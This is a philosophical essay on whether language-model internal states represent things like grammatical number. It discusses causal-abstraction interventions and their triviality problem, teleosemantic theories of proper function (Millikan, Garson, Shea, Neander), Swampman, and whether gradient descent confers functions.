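| Sentence that supplies the state | If it holds the subject's number | If it holds the nearest noun's number |
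|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the model's output matches the algorithm's. Erasing the state would distinguish the two hypotheses much less well, since both predict that the model will do worse without it.

Harding points out that swaps depend on finding two inputs that differ in only one property, which is rarely possible outside simple cases. Swaps also assume that the model represented the second sentence correctly. If it represented "keys" as singular, transferring its state would not transfer plurality.

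A state at one token also carries many properties, so researchers usually try to swap only the part that holds N. Finding that part may require a new set of coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. Earlier experiments found no set of individual neurons that behaved like either of the first two checks. But the algorithm did fit the network once the activation space was rotated so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of neurons.

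Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of it under some translation of this sort. They also suggest that the part of the network that matches a variable can inherit the variable's content. For example, if the inputs stand for shapes and faces, the part that matches the check on the two faces represents whether their expressions are the same. This argument assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, so it explains what a language model's intermediate states represent only if something else explains what its input and output words represent.

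### When every algorithm fits

A permissive enough translation can make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues construct a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. One component checks whether the first pair match, but nothing uses its result, and no component separately checks the second pair. Another component computes the whole answer from all four objects in one step, and the output copies that answer.

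Still, the algorithm with two separate checks is an abstraction of this circuit. The second pair match exactly when the idle component agrees with the final answer, so a translation can define "the second pair match" as "these two components agree". Interventions on the new variables then have exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. But to "set" one of these variables, the experimenter has to replace the rules the circuit's components follow, not just change a number.

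Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the translation can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
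- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because each pattern of activations identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough translation can therefore map each pattern to the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When the experimenter makes a swap, the translation can produce a pattern of activations that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The match is perfect, but it is due mostly to the translation.

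Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear translations that matched even networks that could not perform the task. One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". Among the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to do this. Yet the translations achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. These untrained models do not solve the task, so the perfect accuracy cannot show that they solve it by checking the order of the names.

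The practical result is slightly less general than the theorem. In a small network trained on the two-pairs task, one algorithm copied the first object before computing the answer, and its accuracy stayed around 50% whichever translation Sutter and colleagues used. They think their non-linear translation was too small to find the match, since the activations seemed to contain the information.

The theorem revives an old worry in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Many philosophers assumed that adding causal requirements would solve this problem. Geiger and colleagues accept that the result of Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument, because causal abstraction already includes such requirements.

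They also see value in the proof because it gives a method for controlling a network in terms of an algorithm's variables, and many philosophers expect a causal explanation to provide this kind of control. They are inclined to say that, for one narrowly specified behaviour, any match of this kind is enough for the network to implement the algorithm.

That seems too permissive for a theory of what the parts do. Cummins requires an analysis to explain how *this* system has its capacity. In the circuit, the component that checks the first pair contributes nothing to the answer, so an analysis that relies on its contribution is false, however well the translated interventions work. The theorem shows only that success on swaps does not guarantee that an analysis meets Cummins's condition, not that every analysis meets it.

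### Which translations should count?

One restriction is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this restriction when they followed the 410-million-weight model through training. A complex non-linear translation was almost perfectly accurate from the start, thousands of steps before the model could do the task. The accuracy of a linear translation rose roughly as the model's performance did, as we would expect if the translation were detecting something the model had learned.

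But Sutter and colleagues say that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. A network need not encode everything linearly, so allowing only linear translations may hide real structure. In the two-pairs task, linear translations did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear translations did well at every layer. The linear result might mean that the algorithm's variables are in the earlier layers, or just that the third layer encodes them non-linearly. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may be solving part of it themselves.

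*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that even rotations are unsafe. In its hypothetical example of subject–verb agreement, one direction in a model controls whether the verb is singular or plural, and an extra neuron affects nothing. A translation can pick out a direction at 45 degrees to both and so treat them as a single feature.

For example, suppose the number direction has the value +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the idle neuron has the value +2 in formal text and −2 in informal text. An experimenter takes a formal sentence with a plural subject, which has the values (2, 1) with the idle neuron first, and swaps in the diagonal component from an informal sentence that also has a plural subject, (−2, 1). The sentences differ by (−4, 0), and the diagonal part of that difference is (−2, −2). Adding it to the original values gives (0, −1), so the model now produces a singular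 verb. The experimenter might conclude that the model uses formality to choose verbs, even though the neuron that records formality has no effect on the model's output.

In this example, swapping the two values separately would reveal the mistake, because changing only the idle neuron does nothing. But in a real model, the researcher would first have to know that part of the direction was idle.

Another option is to accept more complex translations only when they improve accuracy enough to justify the complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled how to make it. The most promising restriction is to test a translation on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This is what we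 would expect if the translation had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses.

Geiger and colleagues also explain why new cases matter. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation, and our explanation is that the child checks each pair and compares the results. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child failed, we would conclude that the state we had found represented at best sameness among the original objects, not sameness in general. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which linearly located variables helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

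To test the number state this way, a researcher could find a direction using "keys", "cabinets" and other common nouns, then swap its value between "The wug near the cabinet" and "The wugs near the cabinet", where "wug" is an invented word. If the verb changes as predicted, the direction probably carries grammatical number in a form that the model applies to new nouns. If it doesn't, the direction may contribute to agreement only for the nouns used to find it, and the claim that it represents plurality should be limited to those nouns.

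## What is a proper function?

In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. Making thumping noises isn't their function, even though doctors find the noises useful, because that isn't why hearts are there. Two years later, Cummins denied that what a heart does is among the causes of its being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and describes much of the later literature as refining its idea.

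The difficulty with the word "because" is that a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping can't have caused it to exist. Wright denied that "because it does Z" just meant "because things like it did Z in the past". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that he never explains how else a fact about the present could be the cause. The historical solution appeals to earlier hearts. A child has a heart partly because her ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to have children.

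*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) gives three reasons to define functions by history in this way. First, the definition separates functions from lucky accidents. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why people have noses. Second, it lets a function explain why a trait exists. If zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies, as some biologists think, then the function of the stripes explains why zebras aren't all one colour. Third, a trait can keep its function after losing the ability to perform it, because its history doesn't change.

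### Millikan's account

Millikan gave the most influential historical account in a 1984 book. In simplified form, an item has doing F as a proper function if:

1. it belongs to a family whose members are copied from earlier members,
2. some of those earlier members did F, partly thanks to properties that the copying preserved, and
3. the item exists partly because they did F.

Hearts count as copies because organisms inherit the genes for them, and words count because speakers learn them from other speakers. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, considers copying the central insight of the account. A copy's history includes the earlier items it was copied from and the circumstances in which some copies survived and others did not.

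None of the three conditions concerns what the item can do now. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump, because it descends from hearts that did and exists partly because they did. Millikan argues that theories based on present abilities can't adequately explain why the diseased heart belongs with the healthy ones. Resemblance isn't enough, because a piece of driftwood doesn't become an oar by looking like one. It doesn't help to say that most members of the kind succeed, because perhaps most mating displays fail to attract a mate, even though that is what they are for. If a disease ruined most hearts, their function would still be to pump, because what matters is how the ancestral hearts helped to produce later ones.

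A trait can also lose a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's functions. This includes selection that maintains an already universal trait by removing harmful mutations as they arise.

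An account based on copying has the awkward consequence that a new trait has no proper function when it first appears. If a mutation gives one animal a useful new enzyme, only the enzymes of its descendants can have a proper function, however much the enzyme helps the first animal.

### Functions for new things

Many new things seem to have functions. Suppose a chameleon settles on a background new to its species, and its skin produces a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no ancestors, but it seems to be for hiding the animal.

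Millikan's solution is that mechanisms can pass functions on to what they produce. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with the example of a chameleon, assuming that it changes colour for camouflage and not to signal to other chameleons. The mechanism that rearranges the skin's pigments has an ordinary proper function, which is to produce a pattern that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. This function is *relational*, because it specifies the pattern only by its relation to something else. Once the chameleon sits on a particular background, the mechanism acquires the more specific function of producing the pattern that matches that background. Millikan calls this an *adapted* proper function.

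The pattern itself has a *derived* proper function. It inherits only the functions that the mechanism performs by producing the pattern, such as hiding the chameleon from predators.

A bee's waggle dance has more stages. The mechanism that produces the dance has the function of making it correspond to the location of some nectar, so that other bees fly there and bring the nectar back. If the nectar is to the southeast, the resulting dance has the derived functions of sending the bees southeast and of bringing in nectar, even if no bee has performed that exact dance before.

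The mechanism may also go slightly wrong and produce a pattern that doesn't match. On Roloff's version of the definition, the pattern still has a derived function if the process that produced it is close enough to the one selection favoured. Such a pattern is supposed to hide the chameleon but can't. The definition sets no threshold for "close enough", and Millikan accepts that there are borderline cases where a producer partly fails.

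Critics object that theories based on selection can't explain how anyone thinks about democracy or microwave ovens, which played no part in human evolution. Roloff replies that there may be a mechanism whose general function is to form concepts of whatever a person has just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies. This account is speculative, but it shows that a new content doesn't require its own evolutionary history.

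A derived function requires a producer that already has a suitable function. The state at "keys" could get a derived function if the training procedure, or some part of the model, had a suitable function to pass on.

### Selection without copying

Garson argues that the copying requirement is unnecessary. He starts with trial-and-error learning, such as when a rat tries several behaviours, gets food by pressing a lever, and comes to press it more often. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, follow Millikan in treating this as selection within one animal's lifetime, with the earlier presses as "ancestors" of the later ones. Garson agrees that learning creates functions, but he doubts that the rat copies anything. It may be more accurate to say that one disposition lasted while others faded.

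The connections between neurons are a clearer case. A brain keeps some synapses and loses others, partly because of what they do, and a synapse that survives has not made copies of itself. Garson thinks it would be bizarre to let natural selection and learning create functions but not this process. On his generalised selected-effects theory, a function of a trait is any activity that caused one of two things:

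- the trait's differential reproduction within a population, or
- its differential retention within a population.

"Differential" means that the trait did better than some alternative. It isn't enough that the trait lasted and was useful.

Roloff replies that Millikan's theory can already assign functions to synapses, because the mechanism that selects them has a general function from which theirs derive. Garson accepts that this works but finds it a cumbersome way to bring back what the copying requirement excluded. Roloff answers that derived functions are only redescriptions of relational ones, which any theory of this kind needs anyway. For synapses, the dispute is mostly about elegance. The theories give different results when something sorts a population but has no function from which others could derive, because only Garson's theory can then assign functions to the items that remain.

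This more generous account risks assigning functions too widely. Hard rocks on a beach erode more slowly than soft ones, so their hardness seems to have the function of resisting erosion. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks that wear away independently are not a population in this sense, so their hardness has no function. Rocks that grind against each other are more difficult to exclude. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the same problem for organisms, which might acquire functions by competing with other species.

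Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory starts with the outcomes a whole system achieves, such as a movement or the result of an action, and calls some of them task functions. The theory doesn't require copying or a population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome must meet two conditions to count as a task function.

It must be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely passes.

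The outcome must also be *stabilised*. This can happen through natural selection, individual learning, or the outcome's own past contribution to the system's survival, as when getting food keeps a particular animal alive to get food again. Alternatively, someone may have designed the system to produce the outcome.

Shea's theory is more permissive than Garson's in one respect, because a system can stabilise an outcome just by surviving, without outlasting any rival. But it is stricter in requiring robustness, which Garson's theory does not. A synapse that always responds to one input in one way could have a function on Garson's theory, but it would not have a task function on Shea's.

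Shea adds that an internal state represents something only if it has a relation to the environment that the system can exploit to produce the outcome. The relation may be a correlation, such as one between a state and the subject's grammatical number, or a structural correspondence, where relations among states mirror relations among things in the world. The map of fruits in the Qwen3 models looks like a candidate for structural correspondence, because distances between its points reflected which fruits were neighbours.

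### How functions give states content

Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain content. In Fred Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If Joan's state has the function of indicating cats, it represents cats even when a fox causes it. The state then fails to perform its function but still has that function.

The usual test case for what a state is supposed to indicate is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system (the *producer*) produces an internal signal, and its prey-catching system (the *consumer*) responds to the signal by moving the tongue. Millikan and Karen Neander agree that evolution gave both systems their functions, but they derive different contents for the signal from those functions.

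In Millikan's theory, a signal's meaning depends mainly on its consumer, the system that uses it. The function of the frog's prey-catching system is to provide food. Frogs still have this system because it succeeded at this in the past, and those successes required the signal to correspond to food at the place where the tongue went. The signal therefore means that there is frog food there.

Mann and Pain argue that content derived in this way helps explain why the consumer does better by responding to the signal than by behaving the same way regardless. The consumer's success depends on something it can't observe directly. On this theory, we can't fully explain the improvement without mentioning a relation between the signal and the thing that success depends on, and that relation is the signal's content.

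Neander instead looks to the function of the system that produces the representation. A visual system's function includes responding to certain things by going into certain states, and each state represents what the system is supposed to respond to by going into it. The frog's visual system can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. On her account, the frog's signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there.

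The frog's visual system also responds to the light that reaches the eye. Neander argues that the signal represents the object rather than the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

The two theories disagree about which signals are errors. If an experimenter rolls a small black pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, the signal is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows errors. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will attack an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small, dark specks.

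Paul Pietroski invented a species to argue against the consumer's version. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red with a brain state that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection therefore favours the mutation. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made the behaviour useful. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, since a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

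Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf. In her view, the properties that cause a state needn't be the ones it represents, since otherwise no animal could represent food as nutritious. Neander objects that this fits poorly with the science of vision, which explains how animals first represent an object's visible features and only then the deeper properties that matter to survival.

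The consumer theory also seems to make contents too detailed. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly beside a hungry crow. So perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to such detailed conditions, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information. This answer depends on what the producer can detect, and Millikan rejects the label "consumer theory". Her view is probably best understood as using both the producer and the consumer, with more weight on the consumer.

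In a language model, the producer of the number state would be the earlier computations that form it at "keys", and its consumer would be the later computations that use it to favour "are". If training gave these parts functions, we would follow Neander by asking what the earlier computations became sensitive to, and Millikan by asking what had to be true for the later ones to help predict the right verb. The two answers may differ, as they do for the frog.

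It may be hard to divide a model into producers and consumers, because most layers both read earlier results and produce new ones. Shea's theory has an advantage here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't require a neat division of this kind.

### Swampman

If content depends on history, then Davidson's Swampman has no thoughts about anything when he first appears. He greets Davidson's friends by name and makes what sound like witty remarks, and the friends notice no difference. But on the standard teleosemantic theories, his brain states are neither true nor false, because no process of selection or learning has given them functions. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

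Millikan accepts the result. She discusses a similar accidental double, and compares the belief that its heart has a purpose to the belief that fool's gold is gold. She intends her definition to describe what functions are, as "water is H2O" describes what water is, rather than what people have in mind when they use the word. In the real world, anything as intricately organised as a person has a history of selection, so its organisation is excellent evidence that its parts have proper functions. But the organisation doesn't give the parts those functions, just as turning litmus paper red isn't what makes something an acid.

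This is more persuasive about hearts than about minds. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious depends only on the present state of their body. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red, which already sounds like a state with content. Dretske responds that consciousness also depends on history, while Neander and David Papineau deny that a conscious state has to represent anything. Either position is a substantial claim to accept for the sake of a theory of content.

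Papineau also argues that teleosemantics could be true even if Swampman would have thoughts, because it is a claim about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up the aim of reducing content to something more basic. If Swampman could have contentful states without any selection, then having content can't consist in having a history of selection.

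Shea's theory makes the result less drastic. Landau and Keren explain that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, so his thoughts would be empty when he met his first friend. But his states can acquire content, perhaps quickly, once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback.

Another option is to keep the link between function and content but define function without reference to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Swampman's states can then have functions as soon as he exists. But this account of function has also drawn heavy criticism, and it no longer offers a historical explanation of why the trait is there.

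### Weights reached by chance

The accidental version of Pythia-1b is the machine equivalent of Swampman. Suppose the model has a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. The chance of matching it in one random draw is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Millikan's point about evidence therefore also applies here. Anyone who finds a file of weights that predicts English can safely conclude that the weights were trained or copied.

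What the theories imply still depends on a model's exact history. If an engineer copies a trained model to another computer, the copy's states can keep whatever proper functions the original's had, because the copy descends from the original. The accidental model has no such connection, so on the standard theories its states represent nothing.

Shea's reply also applies less well to the accidental model than to Swampman, because Swampman starts learning as soon as he opens his eyes, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The accidental model could answer questions for years without acquiring content by learning, unless someone trained it further.

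*Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses in which something may be optimised. It is historically optimised if some process made it the way it is, as gradient descent does to a language model. It is structurally optimised if its present form is what we would predict if we assumed something had optimised it. The accidental model is optimised only in the structural sense. The essay points out that if this is enough for content, some chance arrangements of gas must have content too, since drifting atoms have probably spelled out "1+1=2" for an instant somewhere in the universe. A reader's reply to the essay suggests also requiring a working producer and consumer, which would exclude the gas and include Swampman. It would also include the accidental model if its layers divide into a producer and a consumer. But content would then depend on causal roles and would not require proper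 functions.

A less far-fetched case separates the historical theories from each other. Suppose an engineer with unlimited time generates random files of weights and tests how well each one predicts text. Whenever a new file does better than the best so far, she keeps it and deletes the old one; otherwise she deletes the new one. Chance produced the final file, but she kept it because it predicted text well. On Garson's theory, a state that contributed to that performance could acquire a function at that point, because the engineer kept the file over others. On Millikan's, the state would have no direct proper function yet, because it isn't a copy of anything. If the engineer then copied the file because it predicted well, the corresponding state in the copy could have one.

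## Does gradient descent give internal states proper functions?

Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a single set of weights. It never chooses between rival sets, as an engineer does when keeping the best of many random weight files. Historical theories of function differ on whether a process like gradient descent counts as selection. These positions are easier to judge after following one weight through a training step.

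### One step of training

Suppose a model only has to choose between "is" and "are". One number in its activations, h, is +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, and a single weight, w, connects h to the output. The probability of "are" is p = σ(wh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Let y be 1 when "are" comes next in the training text and 0 when "is" does. The rate at which the loss changes as w increases is then

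$$\frac{dL}{dw} = (p - y)\,h$$

Gradient descent moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, so a negative rate makes w larger. At w = 0, the model gives each verb a probability of 0.5. For a plural subject followed by "are", the rate is (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. For a singular subject followed by "is", it is (0.5 − 0) × (−1) = −0.5, so both kinds of sentence increase w by the same amount. One step of size 1 gives w = 0.5 and raises the probability of "are" after a plural subject to about 0.62.

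Suppose h carried something irrelevant, such as whether the sentence began on an odd or even line of the file. Half the sentences would give −0.5 and half +0.5, so the average would be zero. If the weight started at 0.5 instead of zero, the average would be about +0.12, and training would shrink the connection.

The number of the nearest noun is a more useful cue. If it agrees with the verb 90% of the time, the average is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. Training strengthens the connection from this cue almost as quickly as the one from the subject's number.

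Training also changes the earlier weights that produce h. How it changes them depends on

$$\frac{dL}{dh} = (p - y)\,w$$

When w is zero, this rate is zero, however wrong the prediction was. Once w is 0.5, the rate for a plural subject followed by "are" is (0.62 − 1) × 0.5, or about −0.19, and training adjusts the earlier weights to increase h. If w had started at −0.5, training would have decreased h, and negative values would have come to mark plurals. So training shapes the state only through the later computations that use it. In a real model, many computations may use the same state, and the rate is the sum of their contributions.

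This helps theories on which the consumer helps fix a state's content, because it guarantees that the consumer has a part in the state's history. It also limits what that history can include. If a plural-noun feature never affected verbs, for example, training can't have shaped it through such an effect.

### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober used a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy contains balls of several sizes, and a child shakes them down through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and in this toy the smallest balls are all green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, because their size got them through the holes. Proper functions depend on selection *for*, so making a noise isn't a proper function of the heart, because hearts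 weren't selected for it.

The same distinction applies to the weight w. Suppose that plural subjects are especially common in recipes, so that h also correlates with whether the text is a recipe. Training strengthens the connection because h matches the verb, and would have strengthened it just as much if plural subjects had been spread evenly over every kind of text. Training therefore selects a state that correlates with recipes, but it doesn't select the state for that correlation.

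A state that carries the nearest noun's number is a harder case. Training strengthens it because it matches the verb in 90% of sentences, since the nearest noun is usually the subject or has the same number as the subject. The other 10% of sentences push towards weakening it. We could say that training selected the state for carrying the nearest noun's number, which it does reliably, or for carrying the subject's number, which it does imperfectly. The average of −0.4 is the same under both descriptions. Neander's producer-based theory and Millikan's consumer-based theory would choose between them in different ways.

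The formula also has no term for whether a sentence is true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations, because the feedback depends only on which token came next. A model that accurately predicts a false sentence in the corpus has a low loss on that sentence. True sentences may still be more probable than false ones in a good corpus, but then pre-training selects true continuations for being probable. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière are sympathetic to a similar view of pre-training.

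### Does training copy anything?

Millikan's basic definition requires copying, but gradient descent overwrites each weight with a slightly different number, which isn't copying in the ordinary sense. Still, each new weight is nearly the same as the old one and derived from it, so we might treat successive versions of a connection as ancestors and descendants. Mann and Pain treat a rat's lever presses this way. They add that the relationship between learning and natural selection is unsettled, and that teleosemantics requires only some relevant similarity between the two.

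This comparison hides a difference between the rat and the language model. The rat has to press the lever before food can reinforce the pressing. At w = 0, the state h had no effect on the output, so training first strengthened the connection because a stronger one *would* have lowered the loss, not because of anything the connection had already done.

Later steps fit the definition better, although a successful connection survives because training changes it little. As the connection gets stronger, the model predicts the verb better and training changes the connection less. The rate falls in size from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.38 at w = 0.5 and 0.05 at w = 3. But if the connection had been lowering the probability of the right verb, training would have reversed it, so its past effects help to explain why it is still there.

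The case for proper functions is stronger when developers use weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Suppose each step removes 1% of w. Then w settles at about 3.4, where the increase from the loss gradient balances the shrinkage, and the probability of the right verb is about 0.97. If the subject's number stopped predicting the verb, w would shrink toward zero. Natural selection similarly maintains a useful trait by removing harmful mutations.

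Millikan's theory can also apply to the state indirectly, through derived functions. Programmers copy the code for gradient descent from project to project because it lowered the loss in earlier ones. The procedure therefore has its own proper function, roughly to produce weights that predict whatever text it is given. This function is relational, like that of the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to its background, with the training corpus in place of the background. The connection from h to the verb would have the derived function of helping to predict that corpus. This argument doesn't require the weights to have ancestors, so it avoids the problem with the first step. It serves Millikan better than trying to find copies inside a training run.

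### Does selection need a population?

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues against Sober that selection doesn't require a population. His simplest example uses one combination lock, with no copying. The lock has 23 wheels, each showing a letter, and someone who tries one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the target phrase. If each letter stays fixed once it is right, the search takes about ten minutes.

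Arthur gives three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection. The features of a system must vary randomly, some states must last longer than others, and a new state must be about as persistent as the recent ones. He thinks gradient descent meets all three. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, which makes the weights vary. Weights change more slowly the closer they are to their best values, so states near those values last longer. The steps are small, so each state resembles the one before.

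One objection is that the variation isn't random, since gradient descent calculates which change would help. Arthur replies that a biased search does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding. The comparison isn't very close, because a breeder chooses between animals that already differ. But the objection matters more for whether training counts as "selection" than for whether it gives states functions. A selected-effects theory requires a state to exist because of its effects, and a procedure that calculates those effects in advance ties the state to them even more closely than blind trial and error does.

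Persistence is a more serious problem for Arthur's account. A state that no later computation uses can persist unchanged throughout training because dL/dh is zero, even though the state does nothing. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that increases persistence, so he would need to exclude such cases to get from adaptations to functions.

Mathematical work on evolution seems to bring gradient descent closer to natural selection. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Russell Lande's equation for the evolution of a trait is literally gradient ascent:

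$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar{W}$$

Here z̄ is the average value of the trait, G is its heritable variance, and W̄ is average fitness. *Direct From Darwin* also describes a class of evolutionary algorithms, based on a model from population genetics, that becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a strict limit. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes one law for learning algorithms and natural selection.

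Even given these results, gradient descent still lacks a population. Imagine many models with slightly different values of w near zero, whose log fitness is minus their loss. If the variance of w is 0.01, Lande's equation changes the average w by about 0.005 in one generation. If all the models are identical, the variance is zero and the average doesn't change. But gradient descent changes w in a single model by 0.5 in one step of size 1. Historical theories of function are about why a change happened, and two processes can follow the same path for different reasons.

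Perhaps the population under selection is inside the model. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as an initial stock of variation, from which training selects and stabilises the fittest configurations. Training changes nearly all of these weights. If it only kept some and discarded the rest, it would be a sieve, which Arthur excludes from cumulative selection because no new variation arises. Garson's definition of a population suggests a better way to develop the idea, because it requires only that the members affect each other's chances of persisting.

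Connections in a network affect each other during training. Suppose a model has one connection from the subject's number and another from the nearest noun's number, both starting at zero, and the verb always agrees with the subject. After one average step of size 1, their weights are 0.5 and 0.4. The next step adds 0.21 to the nearest noun's weight. Without the subject's connection, it would have added 0.30, because the model would still be making larger errors. If training continues, the nearest noun's weight levels off at about 1.1, compared with 2.2 if the nearest noun's number were the only cue.

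The two connections compete in a sense, since each reduces the error that would have strengthened the other. Garson's theory could apply here if growing stronger or weaker counts as persisting or disappearing, although a connection with a weight near zero is still part of the network. Garson already says that a rat's disposition can acquire a function by lasting while others fade, so it would be hard for him to rule out connections for that reason alone.

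However, *Models don't get reward* points out that gradient descent favours the bottoms of large basins of fairly small loss, whereas the selection metaphor suggests a uniform choice among all networks with very small loss. A state may be there partly because it was easy to reach from the starting weights. Its contribution to prediction can explain why training kept it without explaining why the model has that state rather than another that would have worked just as well.

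### Is feedback enough?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning from feedback can create functions without a population. His example is AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories. After some training, a certain pattern of activations might correlate with images of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the combinations of weights through which the pattern produces the answer "panda". Butlin holds that when learning stabilises a feature because of an effect it has, the feature's function is to have that effect.

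He identifies five elements in processes of this kind: an entity with features that can change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs, and feedback that determines which features persist. In next-token prediction, the entity is the model, the features are its weights, and the environment is the corpus. The inputs are stretches of text and the outputs are probabilities. The feedback is the difference between those probabilities and the actual next token.

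Butlin accepts that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, because natural selection makes traits more or less common in a population, while learning preserves or modifies the features of one system. He follows Shea in thinking that the two processes are still alike in the way that matters, since both can build up complex abilities that produce their outcomes robustly. He adds that learning methods always come from natural selection or design and so have functions themselves, which should make us more confident that what they produce has functions too.

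This doesn't make a language model an agent. Butlin thinks that agents learn to produce outputs for the sake of later rewards, and a model's predictions in pre-training don't affect the text it sees next. But something can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

A theory that bases functions on feedback needs a criterion for which effects count as functions. Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's theory with the example of a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't its function. Similarly, a unit in some neural network designs can become "dead", meaning that it outputs zero for every input. Training then can't change the unit's incoming weights, so it stays dead because its output is zero.

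Butlin has an answer to this, since he says that an effect creates a function only if it stabilises the feature by helping to bring about the right kind of feedback. The dead unit's inactivity blocks correction without improving any prediction. But training stabilised the connections that produce and read the number state because that state improves predictions.

The number state can also qualify on Shea's theory, for much the same reason. Choosing the right verb is a robust outcome, since Pythia-1b succeeds with many different nouns, and feedback stabilised it. The absence of rivals therefore rules out functions on theories that allow selection only in a population of competing individuals, and makes it hard to say that the weights have direct proper functions in Millikan's sense. Internal states can still have derived functions in her sense, or functions on Butlin's and Shea's accounts.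 They can also have functions on Garson's theory if the connections inside a model form a population.

### Which part has the function?

Training changes weights, but the states that researchers study are patterns of activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein say that a weight configuration's role in minimising the loss during training determines its function. This fits what training does, but it leaves open how activations could have functions. A sentence that nobody has written before produces new activations, which training never kept or rejected and which vanish once the model has processed the text.

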